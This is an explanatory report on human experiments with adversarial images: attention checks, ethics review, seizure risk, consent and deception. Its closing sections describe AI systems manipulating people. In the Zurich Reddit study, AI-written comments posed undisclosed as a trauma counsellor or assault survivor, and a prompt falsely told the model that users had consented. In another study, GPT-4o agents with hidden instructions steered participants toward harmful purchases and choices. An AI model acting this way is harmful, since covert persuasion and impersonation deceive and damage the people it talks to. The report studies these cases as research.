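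Participants may still have given up more often on the faintest perturbations, where the two images are hardest to tell apart. Only some of this would count as inattention, since someone who looks properly, sees no difference and guesses has resisted the attack. Lapses at the rates Gyles and colleagues measured would account for less than one point of the 33-point gap.

### Keeping participants attentive

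The simplest way to avoid the decline is to stop early. Gyles and colleagues limited their main task to 12 minutes partly because they feared online participants would quit a longer one. Breaks also help. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Hemmerich and colleagues report that people can do better when they control the pace, which most image-labelling experiments already allow. Rewards have also improved performance, but only briefly.

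Researchers look for signs that someone has stopped trying. Reznik and colleagues combined four: answers in under a second, mistakes on catch trials, different answers to a repeated image, and runs of more than five identical responses. They set the rules in a pilot study and applied them unchanged in the main study, so they could not choose whom to exclude after seeing the results.

Catch trials are good at detecting people who have given up completely. Someone who guesses every time has a one in 256 chance of answering eight two-way catch trials correctly. Catch trials are much worse at detecting people whose attention drifts in and out, because someone who lapses and guesses on 20% of trials still gets all eight right 43% of the time. Excluding people for a single mistake also removes about 18% of those who lapse on only 5% of trials.

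In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), participants label small pictures of digits or objects. The attention checks are unaltered pictures in the same format, which makes them harder to spot as checks. Participants can also press a "Cannot tell" button, which helps to separate recognition from lucky guesses.

The experimenter can correct for the remaining lapses by solving the formula for the true rate. If the lapse rate is 20% and the observed rate is 58%, the true rate is (0.58 − 0.10)/0.80 = 60%. *Sensory cue-combination in the context of newly learned categories* applies the same principle by treating people's choices as a mixture of real discrimination and random guessing. The correction removes the bias but doesn't recover the lost information, so the experimenter still needs 1.56 times as many trials.

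The correction also depends on a good estimate of the lapse rate. Doubling the error rate on catch trials gives a rough estimate, but people can make perceptual mistakes even on easy stimuli. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* therefore defines lapses as the errors that would remain no matter how strong the stimulus became.

### The people who get excluded

Excluding inattentive participants gives a cleaner measurement, but it may also remove the people an attacker would find easiest to fool. Someone who doesn't look at the image can't be fooled by it, because their answer doesn't depend on it. But someone who only glances at it may be easier to fool, since Elsayed and colleagues' images worked mainly on people who saw them briefly. Either kind of participant may fail a catch trial.

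Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 10% of participants only glance at the images and choose the attack's answer 70% of the time, while the rest choose it 52% of the time. The rate for the whole sample is 53.8%. If the researchers use catch trials to exclude everyone who only glances, they report 52% and miss the group on which the attack works best.

Excluding participants who fail attention checks makes sense in a study of what human vision can resist at its best. It is a poor way to estimate how many people an image would fool in ordinary life, where nobody has to pass a check first. Researchers could report results with and without these participants, but only if they let them finish. The software that Veerabadran and colleagues used ended their sessions early.

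Excluding people for poor performance on the main task is even riskier. Robison and colleagues dropped anyone who reported non-targets more often than targets, which is reasonable in a vigilance study. A similar rule in an experiment on adversarial images could exclude people because the attack fooled them.

### A few observers and many thousands of trials

Online studies usually take a few hundred answers from each of many people, but some vision scientists collect thousands from each of a few. In the main experiment of *Noise Provides New Insights on Contrast Sensitivity Function*, each observer completed 18,000 trials in 15 sessions of about 75 minutes, with a compulsory one-minute break every 80 trials. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* draws on 614,050 trials, including 100,075 from four observers in one experiment.

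These numbers are large enough for a direct search. A full-length run like those in Reznik and colleagues' study has 11,000 candidates, so an observer who gave 18,000 answers could judge every candidate once, with 7,000 trials left over. Together, the four observers could give about nine answers per candidate. At the $20 an hour that Harrington and Deza paid, 18,000 trials at that pace would cost about $375, or 2 cents each, slightly less than the online price.

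Performance can improve from one session to the next. In *Distributed Neural Plasticity for Shape Learning in the Human Visual Cortex*, observers practised recognising a set of shapes for three days, with 400 trials a day and feedback on their errors. Each session ended with a 96-trial test, without feedback, that mixed practised and new shapes. In the first of the two experiments, performance on the two kinds of shape did not differ reliably after the first day, but it differed clearly after the second. Over the three days, observers improved on the practised shapes but not on the new ones. Klein and Feltmate mention a similar report from a 1961 symposium, in which practice from one day to the next increased correct detections and reduced false ones.

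This kind of improvement is a problem for a search. An observer who has judged thousands of versions of the same cat picture may learn to recognise the perturbation and discount it, so r*, the size of the smallest perturbation that fools that person, could rise during the search. Changing the original picture often might limit the learning, since the practice with shapes did not carry over to new shapes. Withholding feedback might also help.

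The people who take part in these studies are also unusual. The eight observers in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* each completed nine one-hour sessions, judging whether images that produce the same response in a model of early vision also look the same to people. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in vision laboratories who had done similar experiments, and one was an author of the study. Such people are probably among the hardest to fool, so an attack that fails on them might still work on a distracted stranger. If a search found an image that fooled one of them, the effect might depend on that person's eyesight or habits, and the researchers would have to test the image on other people to find out.

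## Which stimuli will an ethics board let researchers show?

An ethics board usually has to approve researchers' plans before they can show anyone an image. Boards readily accept mild tasks such as naming the animal in a photograph. An open-ended search is harder to approve because the board has to decide before anyone knows which images the search will produce.

### Who has to ask

In the United States, most boards work under the Common Rule, a federal regulation. Federal agencies first published it in 1991 and revised it heavily in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), covers research on people that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. It defines research as a systematic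 investigation designed to add to general knowledge. A person counts as a human subject if a researcher obtains information by interacting with them or manipulating their surroundings, which includes showing them a picture and recording their answer.

Each board has at least five members. They must include at least one person whose main concerns are scientific, one whose main concerns are nonscientific, and one with no other tie to the institution. No member may help review a project in which they have a conflicting interest.

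### How a board decides

How closely a board reviews a study depends mostly on the study's risk. Under the Common Rule, a study has minimal risk if the harm or discomfort it might cause is no more likely and no worse than what people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests.

Some low-risk studies are exempt and need either no board approval or only a limited check on privacy. Others qualify for expedited review, in which the chair or an experienced member can approve the study alone but can't refuse it. Everything else goes to a meeting of the board, where a majority of those present must vote in favour.

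The board checks how researchers will choose participants, obtain their consent and protect their privacy. To approve a study, it must also find that the researchers have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, including the importance of the knowledge gained. Someone who spends 20 minutes labelling altered photographs gains little apart from the pay, so the case for such a study depends almost entirely on what researchers might learn from it. That probably puts an open-ended search at a disadvantage, because its designers can't promise that it will find anything.

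Under the Common Rule, boards should also disregard the possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from the research, such as effects on public policy. This wording suggests that a board shouldn't refuse a search because someone might later misuse a reliable method of fooling people. The board could still object to the risks to participants.

### The exemption for harmless tasks

The 2017 revision exempted "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree beforehand to take part. The task must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It must also be unlikely to have a significant lasting ill effect, and the researcher must have no reason to expect that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. Examples in the Code of Federal Regulations include playing an online game and solving puzzles under various noise conditions. A study that misleads participants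 about its purpose qualifies only if they agree in advance to be misled.

A federal advisory committee turned these conditions into ten questions, which the US health department published as guidance (HHS, 2017). Boredom, nerves about performance and the stress of a timed task are acceptable. Extremes of heat, cold, noise or light are unacceptable if they are harmful, painful or distressing. In one of the committee's examples of an exempt study, which closely resembles a vision experiment, participants rest their heads on a chin support and look at photographs of mildly sad, frightened or happy faces while a camera records their eye movements.

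A forced-choice task with altered photographs fits this exemption almost perfectly, but the exemption excludes some methods that would make a search more powerful. The committee took "brief" to mean a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. An observer who gives 18,000 answers over 15 sessions, as in one vision study, would far exceed that limit. The committee also excluded body sensors, even very low-risk ones such as EEG electrodes, so the exemption would not cover a search guided by brain signals. Studies outside the exemption can still go ahead, often after expedited review.

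### What boards have approved

Elsayed and colleagues worked mainly at Google Brain, a corporate research group, and obtained an exemption from Quorum Review, an outside board. Their 38 participants only had to press one of two buttons after each picture. One set of pictures showed spiders and snakes, which some people dislike but most have often seen in books and films. The study appeared in 2018, before researchers had to follow the revised Common Rule, so the exemption probably fell under an older category.

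A committee at Ben-Gurion University in Israel approved the study by Reznik and colleagues, in which people sorted computer-generated pictures into categories such as lions, frogs, race cars and garbage trucks. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) also had institutional approval for experiments in which a computer adversary tried to steer people's choices, although participants only pressed keys and made simple decisions.

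None of these tasks came close to what a board would probably refuse. Their approval is weak evidence about where the limit lies, and it gives no reason to think that ethics review kept the attacks weak. Cost is a more likely reason the studies were this mild.

### Companies that pay for their own research

A company that funds its own research may not need an ethics board's approval. The Common Rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for research on the medical products it regulates. A private experiment on altered photographs would normally fall outside both, though state law or a university partner's own policy might still require review. Ghose's *An Overhaul for Human Research* describes an earlier proposal to cover every study at an institution that receives government money, even if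 a company paid for the study, but the current rule does not include that change.

For *Human Subjects Research* (2009), investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, invented an ethics board and advertised its services. A real medical research company asked the fake board to approve its part in trials involving invasive surgery. The board could have approved it because the trials were privately funded and did not involve FDA-regulated drugs or devices.

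A picture-labelling task can fall into this gap, just as surgery can. Google's researchers sought outside review anyway. Journals and conferences often ask about ethics approval, which gives companies that want to publish a reason to seek review. A company that doesn't intend to publish has less reason to, and companies routinely test designs on their own users.

### A different system in England

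England has a national network of research ethics committees for health and social care. The Health Research Authority's *UK REC Policy document* (2026) sets out what the authority expects of them, as the Care Act 2014 requires. The authority's *Annual report research ethics committees (RECs) England* reports that the network had 64 committees and 883 volunteer members in 2023–24, and that at least a third of each committee had to be lay people.

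A study with no serious ethical issues gets a lighter "proportionate review" by some members of a committee, which took a median of 21 days in 2023–24. An American researcher with an exempt study may need only confirmation that it is exempt. At Indiana University, the median time for this ranged from 9 to 13 days, depending on the quarter.

Refused applicants in England can ask a second committee to consider the same application. Seven applicants appealed in 2023–24, and four won approval. Under the Common Rule, a board that refuses a study must explain why and let the researcher respond, but the institution's officials can't overrule the refusal.

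### Approving images that don't exist yet

Researchers planning a direct search can't give the board a complete set of images to inspect. The Common Rule requires researchers to keep to the approved plan until the board has reviewed any change, unless the change is needed to remove an apparent immediate hazard to participants. Minor changes can go through expedited review, but the regulation doesn't specify whether a new image from an approved program counts as a change.

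If every generation of stimuli needed its own amendment, approvals for a long search would take years. At Indiana University, the median time to approve an amendment was between two and five days, depending on the quarter. At that rate, approvals for a search of 500 generations would take between 1,000 and 2,500 days. English committees took a median of 20 days to review substantial amendments, which would come to 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

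An ethics board could approve the procedure for making the images instead of each individual image. The researchers would describe the program that makes the images, the limits on what it can produce, and when they would stop the experiment. The Common Rule does not clearly forbid this, and it is probably the only workable way to review an adaptive experiment.

A board could agree more easily if the range of possible images were narrow. Reznik and colleagues used a generator trained on a standard collection of photographs, and each run blended two of eight everyday categories. They also capped the random part of the generator's input, which helped keep the results close to pictures it had been trained to make. A board could reasonably expect such images to be odd but harmless. If the optimiser could set every pixel of a video freely, it could produce any scene that a screen can show, and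 the researchers could not assure the board that the results would be harmless.

The goal of the search matters too. Li and colleagues' program searched for pictures that made people rate themselves happier. Reversing one sign in the program would make it search for pictures that make people sadder, using the same participants and image generator. A board would have good reason to treat the two searches differently, even though neither team could predict which pictures would appear.

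Using a surrogate model removes much of the difficulty. Reznik and colleagues could have looked through all 1,008 pictures beforehand and removed any upsetting ones. In a direct search, the next image may be due within seconds, too soon for a person to check it. Ethics review therefore gives researchers a reason besides cost to search a model instead, even though that tests people less severely.

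### When to stop

The Common Rule sets no general threshold for stopping a study. Where appropriate, the research plan must provide for monitoring the data to keep participants safe. The institution must have procedures for promptly reporting unexpected problems that put people at risk, and the board can suspend a study linked to unexpected serious harm. The researchers and the board have to work out any more specific stopping rules.

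A search program could manage harms that build up gradually by surveying participants about headaches or distress every few minutes and pausing when too many report them. Such stopping rules are much less useful against a sudden harm that affects one person in thousands, because the first warning may be the injury itself. Photosensitive seizures are the best-documented example of a sudden harm caused by a picture on a screen.

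### Seizures that images provoke

On 16 December 1997, a flashing scene in an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* sent about 685 people in Japan to hospital, most of them children. Many of those who had seizures had never had one before. The scene had a drastic effect on a few viewers and none on nearly everyone else, and an experiment on a few hundred people can easily miss an effect that rare. The scene was not an adversarial example, because nobody had designed it to do harm and a seizure is not a mistake about what a picture shows.

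Light flashes, patterns or colour changes can provoke seizures in up to 1 in 4,000 people, and perhaps more, according to *Visually sensitive seizures* (Fisher, 2022). An earlier review, *Photic- and pattern-induced seizures* (Fisher, Harding and colleagues, 2005), put the figure at about 1 in 10,000 overall and 1 in 4,000 among people aged 5 to 24.

If a share p of the population is susceptible and a study recruits n people without screening them, the chance of including at least one susceptible person is

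P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 400 people and a prevalence of 1 in 4,000, this is 1 − 0.99975⁴⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

| Participants | Chance at 1 in 10,000 | Chance at 1 in 4,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 400 | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| 4,000 | 33% | 63% |

The chance of a seizure is lower than these figures, since a susceptible person must also see something that triggers one. Ordinary photographs with faint perturbations are very unlikely to do so. The risk would be harder to judge in a search that could produce flashing video or strong patterns, especially if it favoured images that provoked a large response, because it might drift towards a trigger without anyone intending it.

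### Testing, filtering and screening

Doctors sometimes show patients flashing lights to find out whether they are photosensitive. They do this under supervision while recording the patient's brain activity with EEG. An abnormal response often appears in the recording before a seizure begins, and staff can then stop the light at once. An online experiment lacks this early warning. Adding EEG to a laboratory study could provide it, but the study would lose its exemption.

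*Visually-provoked seizures* (Fisher, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that some countries require broadcasters to screen media for content that could provoke seizures. An experimenter could likewise have software check every image or video the optimiser produces and discard risky ones before a participant sees them. The check would be quick and would suit a direct search well. However, it would catch only known kinds of trigger, and an optimiser can produce images unlike anything its designers anticipated.

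Vision researchers can also ask volunteers whether they have epilepsy or have ever had a seizure, and exclude those who say yes. This screening is easy and sensible, particularly for displays like the one Elsayed and colleagues used, in which a burst of rapidly changing high-contrast patterns followed each picture. It matters less for still pictures like those Reznik and colleagues used, and their published entry requirements did not mention seizures.

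The screening question can't identify people who don't know they are susceptible. The 2005 review by Fisher and colleagues estimated that between 0.3% and 3% of people have an abnormal EEG response to light or patterns, at least 30 times the share who have seizures from light. A group of 400 would include between 1 and 12 such people on average, and many of them would presumably answer no in good faith.

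### The average participant and the most vulnerable one

Even if a study of ordinary size harms no one, it provides little evidence about rare harms. If 400 people see a stimulus and none are harmed, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 134, because a risk that high would produce no cases 5% of the time. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 4,000 with the same confidence takes about 12,000 people with no cases among them.

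Averages hide vulnerability to adversarial examples in the same way. Suppose an attack fools one person in 4,000 every time and has no effect on anyone else. In a two-way forced choice, the average share of answers that match the attack's target would rise from 50% to 50.0125%. Detecting that difference would take about 125 million answers and cost roughly $3 million, by the formula used earlier for a 52% rate.

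Analyzing each person's answers separately would be far cheaper. If 4,000 people each judged 20 different pairs of images, someone whom the attack always fooled would give the answer it was designed to produce all 20 times, which a guesser would do only about once in a million. This would require 80,000 answers and cost about $1,900. The sample would still have a 37% chance of containing nobody susceptible. Researchers who publish only the average leave out these individual results.

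Ethical safeguards make the most vulnerable people even harder to find. The benign-intervention exemption applies only to adults, although photosensitive seizures are more common in young people. Careful experimenters also turn away anyone with a known risk. These exclusions are justified, but, as with failed attention checks, the results then describe only the people who remain. There is no particular reason to assume that people prone to seizures are also easier to fool.

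### How often boards refuse

Ethics committees rarely refuse studies outright, according to most of the published figures. *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity* reports that an Italian committee rejected 20 of 822 protocols (2.4%) between 2014 and 2018. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* reports that a Thai committee refused 1% of non-clinical studies and 2% of clinical ones. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* reports that the committee refused none of the 138 applications it received in those years.

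Boards ask for changes much more often than they refuse applications. In 2023–24, English committees first gave a provisional opinion on 70% of the applications, other than drug trials, that they considered at full meetings. A provisional opinion means that the committee wants more information or has ethical concerns to settle. Drug trials in England always get a provisional opinion first, and of 608 that did, committees went on to approve 574 and refuse 27. The Italian committee requested revisions to 21% of protocols in 2014 and 57% in 2018.

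One board was much stricter. *Latent variable modeling and its implications for institutional review board review* covers 221 proposals over five years. The board approved 159 and did not approve 56, or about a quarter. It turned down its own organisation's researchers more often than outsiders. Refusal rates vary so much between boards that a single figure would be misleading. Most of these applications were also for medical research, which has risks quite unlike those of looking at pictures.

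When boards ask for changes, they mostly want a better consent form. In *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, researchers submitted one study to 19 boards and another to 16. Seven boards wanted changes to the consent documents for the first study, and eight did for the second. Only two boards in each case wanted changes to the protocol, and 11 of the 19 asked for no changes to the first study. If boards treat perception experiments similarly, review will usually delay researchers by a few weeks and require some redrafting, without changing what participants see.

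But these figures leave out studies that researchers never submitted. A researcher who expects a board to reject a risky search will probably design a milder one, which then counts as an approval, or search a model instead. Boards can therefore strongly influence what researchers try even if they refuse few studies.

### Too strict or too lax

Researchers have long complained that boards are too cautious. The American Association of University Professors discussed social scientists' experiences of review in *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research*, which followed meetings in 1999 and 2000. Relias Media's *Social scientists take issue with IRB aversion to risk* describes a study of 12 active researchers who all believed strongly in protecting participants, but had met onerous policies or what they saw as exaggerated worries about risk. Some suspected that boards feared one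 mistaken approval could shut down all research at an institution. Twelve people are too few to show how common this is, but the motive is plausible because people blame a board for an injury it allowed and rarely notice when it prevents a discovery.

Others think review is too lax. The first known survey of US boards, from 1969, found that 34% had never modified or rejected a project, according to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*. More recently, Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* argues that regulators rely too heavily on boards to report their own violations, and that commercial boards may feel pressure to please clients or investors.

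GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) supports part of this criticism. About 1,800 organisations run some 2,300 boards in the United States. The federal office that enforces the Common Rule for health department research aims for only three or four routine inspections a year, so visiting every organisation once would take at least 450 years. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year from 2010 to 2021. Neither agency had assessed how well boards protect people, partly because no validated measure exists.

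The two complaints are compatible, since a board can be fussy about paperwork and still miss a serious hazard. The board's caution probably matters more to someone planning a search on people. A board with little experience of optimisers may find it easier to approve a fixed set of harmless pictures than to judge whether a program's limits are strict enough, especially if the researchers can't show it the worst image the program might produce.

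## How do consent and limits on deception weaken an experimental attack?

Consent forms protect participants, but they also tell them things that the target of a real attack wouldn't know. Someone who scrolls past an altered photograph has no reason to think anyone altered it, and may never find out.

### What participants get that targets don't

The Code of Federal Regulations lists what American researchers must normally tell people before a study begins: that it is research, what it is for, how long it will last, what they will have to do, what risks the researchers can foresee, and that they can stop at any time without penalty. Researchers also usually keep the stakes small and explain any deception in a debriefing afterwards.

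People who know about the study could look more carefully at each picture and so seem harder to fool than they are in daily life. If they guess what the researchers hope to find and try to help, the study could instead exaggerate an effect.

Participants' right to stop can hide an attack's effect when the people who leave are the ones it works on. Suppose that 100 people start a task and the attack would fool 30 of them. If 10 of those 30 leave because something about the pictures bothers them, and nobody else leaves, the researchers will find that it fooled 20 of 90 people, or 22% instead of 30%.

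Small stakes and limits on pressure could distort the result in opposite directions. People may check a claim more carefully when spending their own savings than when making a pretend purchase, so a pretend purchase may overstate how easily they are fooled. But a real fraudster can frighten or rush victims in ways no ethics board would allow, so an experiment without that pressure may understate how easily they are fooled.

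Debriefing participants makes it harder to use them again, and it prevents researchers from leaving them deceived for a year to see how long the effect lasts. It doesn't affect the answers they have already given.

### The rules on misleading participants

Guidance from Radford University in Virginia distinguishes deception from incomplete disclosure. Telling participants that altered pictures are untouched is deception, while saying only that the study is about judging pictures is incomplete disclosure, because it withholds part of the purpose. Most attacks on perception need only incomplete disclosure, since a faint perturbation doesn't depend on a cover story.

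Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) allows psychologists to deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. They may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably when the person finishes and at the latest when data collection ends, and must let participants withdraw their data.

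The right to withdraw data complicates a direct search. Researchers can delete a participant's answers from the analysis, but those answers have already influenced every later generation of images. People who feel foolish about being tricked may also be the most likely to withdraw, which would remove some of the attack's clearest successes.

The Common Rule is stricter in one respect, since its exemption for harmless tasks covers a deceptive study only if participants agree beforehand to be misled. SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), the federal advisory committee's guidance on the exemption, explains that this requirement respects participants' autonomy. Participants therefore expect a deception, though researchers don't have to reveal what it is.

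Outside the exemption, a board can waive consent or allow researchers to leave out parts of it. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, must be impracticable without the change and must not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must also inform participants afterwards. A vision researcher would struggle to show that an ordinary picture-labelling study is impracticable with consent, because so many have been done that way.

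Universities can add their own limits. The University of Maine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance* forbids deceiving people about significant aspects of a study that would affect their willingness to take part. This rules out many of the attacks most useful to a criminal, because few people would knowingly volunteer for them.

### Does notice change the result?

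Researchers can measure a warning's effect directly by warning a random half of the participants and comparing the two groups. Persuasion researchers have done this many times. Wood and Quinn's 2003 meta-analysis of such experiments, *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, found that a warning generally made people more resistant to the message that followed. One likely reason is that people who expect an argument start thinking of replies to it. Preparing replies would be of little use against a change of a few brightness levels, because there is no argument to rebut.

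Simons's *Monkeying around with the gorillas in our midst* (2010) provides an example closer to perception. It builds on a well-known video in which viewers count basketball passes and often fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. In Simons's new version, the gorilla appeared again, a curtain changed colour and one of the players left. All 23 viewers who already knew about the original video saw the gorilla, compared with a little over half of the 41 who didn't. Only 17% of those who knew about the gorilla noticed either of the other changes, compared with 29% of the rest, but this difference could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

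Knowing about one trick therefore protected people from that trick, with no sign that it protected them from others. Simons did not assign people to the two groups at random, and missing an event while counting passes is a failure of attention, which may have little in common with misjudging an altered photograph. Still, the consent form for a vision experiment normally gives the kind of general notice that didn't help with the curtain. Knowledge is also a poor defence against many illusions. For example, the rows of tiles in the café wall illusion still look slanted to someone who has just measured them.

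Veerabadran and colleagues asked their online participants to use their own perceptual judgment and told them that their answers would be compared with those of a machine doing the same task. Some participants might have tried to outdo the machine, and others might have tried to guess its answers. Everyone received the same message, so the results can't show whether it affected their answers.

The question participants were asked may have mattered more than the notice. Asking which of two nearly identical pictures looks more like a cat prompts people to look for a difference, and someone glancing at a news photograph gets no such prompt. When participants only had to classify a single altered image, they made relatively few errors, even at the largest of the four perturbation sizes. In this respect, the experiment probably made a small bias easier to find than it would be in daily life. Veerabadran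 and colleagues raised the possibility that a perturbation could make a politician look more trustworthy, but did not test it.

A proper test of notice would be cheap. Suppose that people choose the attack's answer on 52% of trials when they know about the machine and 54% when they don't. The number of answers needed in each group is about

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.02² = 9,800

The test would need about 102 people in each group, each giving 96 answers. At the 2.4 cents per answer used earlier, participants would earn about $470 in total. If people differ a lot in how strongly the images affect them, the test would need more participants. The researchers would only have to withhold part of the study's purpose from one group until the end, which a board could readily approve.

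### Stopping at 150 volts

Protecting participants can also mean ending an experiment before it has measured what the researchers want to know. The best-known example comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram's research on obedience in the early 1960s. He told volunteers to give another person electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that, and many became extremely distressed.

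Elms (2009) writes that ethics boards later discouraged or prevented researchers from repeating and extending Milgram's obedience experiments. Jerry Burger's replication, published in 2009, was the first close one in the United States for several decades. Burger obtained approval partly by stopping everyone at 150 volts, when the supposed victim first demands to be let out. He also screened out people who might find the procedure too upsetting, and told participants at least three times that they could leave and keep their $50.

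In the version of Milgram's experiment that Burger copied, 33 of 40 people went past 150 volts, and 26 of those 33 (79%) continued to the end, at 450 volts. In Burger's main condition, 28 of 40 people (70%) were ready to go on when the experimenter stopped them. If 79% of them would also have continued to the end, full obedience would have been about 55%. But that estimate relies on people tested almost half a century earlier, and Burger's own data are compatible with any rate from 0 to 70%.

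The repeated reminders that people could leave had no clear effect either. The gap between 33 and 28 out of 40 could be due to chance, and the screening might account for some of it.

These experiments concern obedience and are not evidence about perception, but vision studies can also have to stop early. If a vision study ends as soon as participants report discomfort, it can't show what longer exposure would have done to them, and researchers must extrapolate from the exposures that the ethics board allowed.

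### A week on Facebook

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some friends' posts from the feeds of 689,003 users without telling them about the experiments (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). It hid posts containing positive words in one experiment and posts containing negative words in the other. Depending on the user, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out whenever the feed loaded. For the control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random.

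The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it hid negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06.

The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations (d = 0.02). The paper reports the smallest as 0.001, but the accompanying test statistic implies about 0.01. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.02 between two groups takes about 39,200 people per group, or 78,400 in total, which is more than a third of the active members that Prolific lists.

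Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined. Cornell University, where two of the three researchers had worked or studied, judged that its ethics rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

The journal published an expression of concern a month after the article appeared in print. Verma acknowledged in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, and that the editors had considered the article appropriate to publish. Verma was still concerned that the company might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

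The tiny effect in Facebook's experiment is weak evidence that people's moods are hard to manipulate. Facebook used a list of emotional words to choose which posts to hide, and did not try to find the posts that would affect someone most. It measured the outcome by the wording of people's own posts, which may be a poor guide to how they felt.

### Chatbots on a debating forum

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment much closer to an attack. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), argues that earlier studies of AI persuasion relied heavily on paid participants who knew they were being observed. To avoid this, the team posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

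Between November 2024 and March 2025 the team replied to 1,061 posts, assigning each at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the writer's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the writer's last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, the team used a model it had trained further on comments that had won deltas.

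The search for each post was small. The software wrote 16 replies, and an AI judge, used as the surrogate model, compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content before it was posted.

| Type of comment | Share that won a delta |
| --- | --- |
| AI, personalised | 18.0% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% |
| AI, trained on past winners | 9.0% |
| Other users | 2.7% |

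The personalised comments also did better than 98% of the forum's experts, who were regular commenters with at least 30 deltas already. This is a harder comparison than the 2.7% average, which includes everyone who replied. The model trained on past winners did the worst of the three, although it had the most direct information about what had worked on people.

The results are less certain than they look because the team excluded posts that were later deleted, which were more than half of the total, leaving 478. If the three groups were equal in size and none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the overall success rate would have been about 6.6% instead of 14.6%. That is still more than twice the rate for other users, although a fair comparison would have to treat deleted posts the same way for both.

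A delta is also an odd measure of being fooled, because the people who award one have asked strangers to change their minds, and some of them may have been right to change them. Users were more clearly mistaken about who had written the comments. The team reports that no user suggested during the experiment that AI had written them.

The study compared AI comments with other people's comments. It had no group of consenting participants who read the same arguments, so it can't show whether people would have been harder to persuade if they had known.

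### The aftermath

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The forum banned undisclosed AI, and according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*, the moderators called the project psychological manipulation. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that in some comments the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* found that one of the team's prompts to the AI model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

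The researchers replied that they had ethics approval and that the threat from persuasive AI was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. According to the university's account in Ho (2025), a faculty ethics committee had reviewed a four-part project on using AI to reduce political polarisation that included the forum experiment. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the committee had warned that the experiment would be exceptionally challenging and had recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding.

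Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but had given the principal investigator a warning. The committee judged the risks minimal, according to The Decoder. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer announced formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the university said its committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

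The team got realistic conditions by not asking for consent, but the backlash kept the full results from being published. Other researchers have only an eight-page abstract to work from, and no ethics committee is likely to approve repeating the experiment in the same way.

### Consenting people and agents with hidden aims

People can consent to an experiment without being told its main purpose. For *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited 233 people for what they described as a study of personalised AI help with decisions. Each participant worked through three scenarios, either about purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had four options, one that was best for the imaginary user and three that were harmful in some way. A harmful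 option might be a fitness tracker that cost more than the user could afford, or one that did not exist.

Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns and rated the options again. About a third of the agents were neutral. The others had a hidden instruction to steer the person towards a particular harmful option, and some of these also received a list of known manipulation tactics. All the agents ran on GPT-4o and had the participant's scores on a short personality test.

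In the purchasing scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative agent, 59.6% with the agent that also had the list of tactics and 28.3% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% for the manipulative agent and 35.8% for the neutral one.) In the emotional scenarios the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%, in the same order. With the manipulative agent, 5.3% of people switched to the best purchase, compared with 31.7% with the neutral one.

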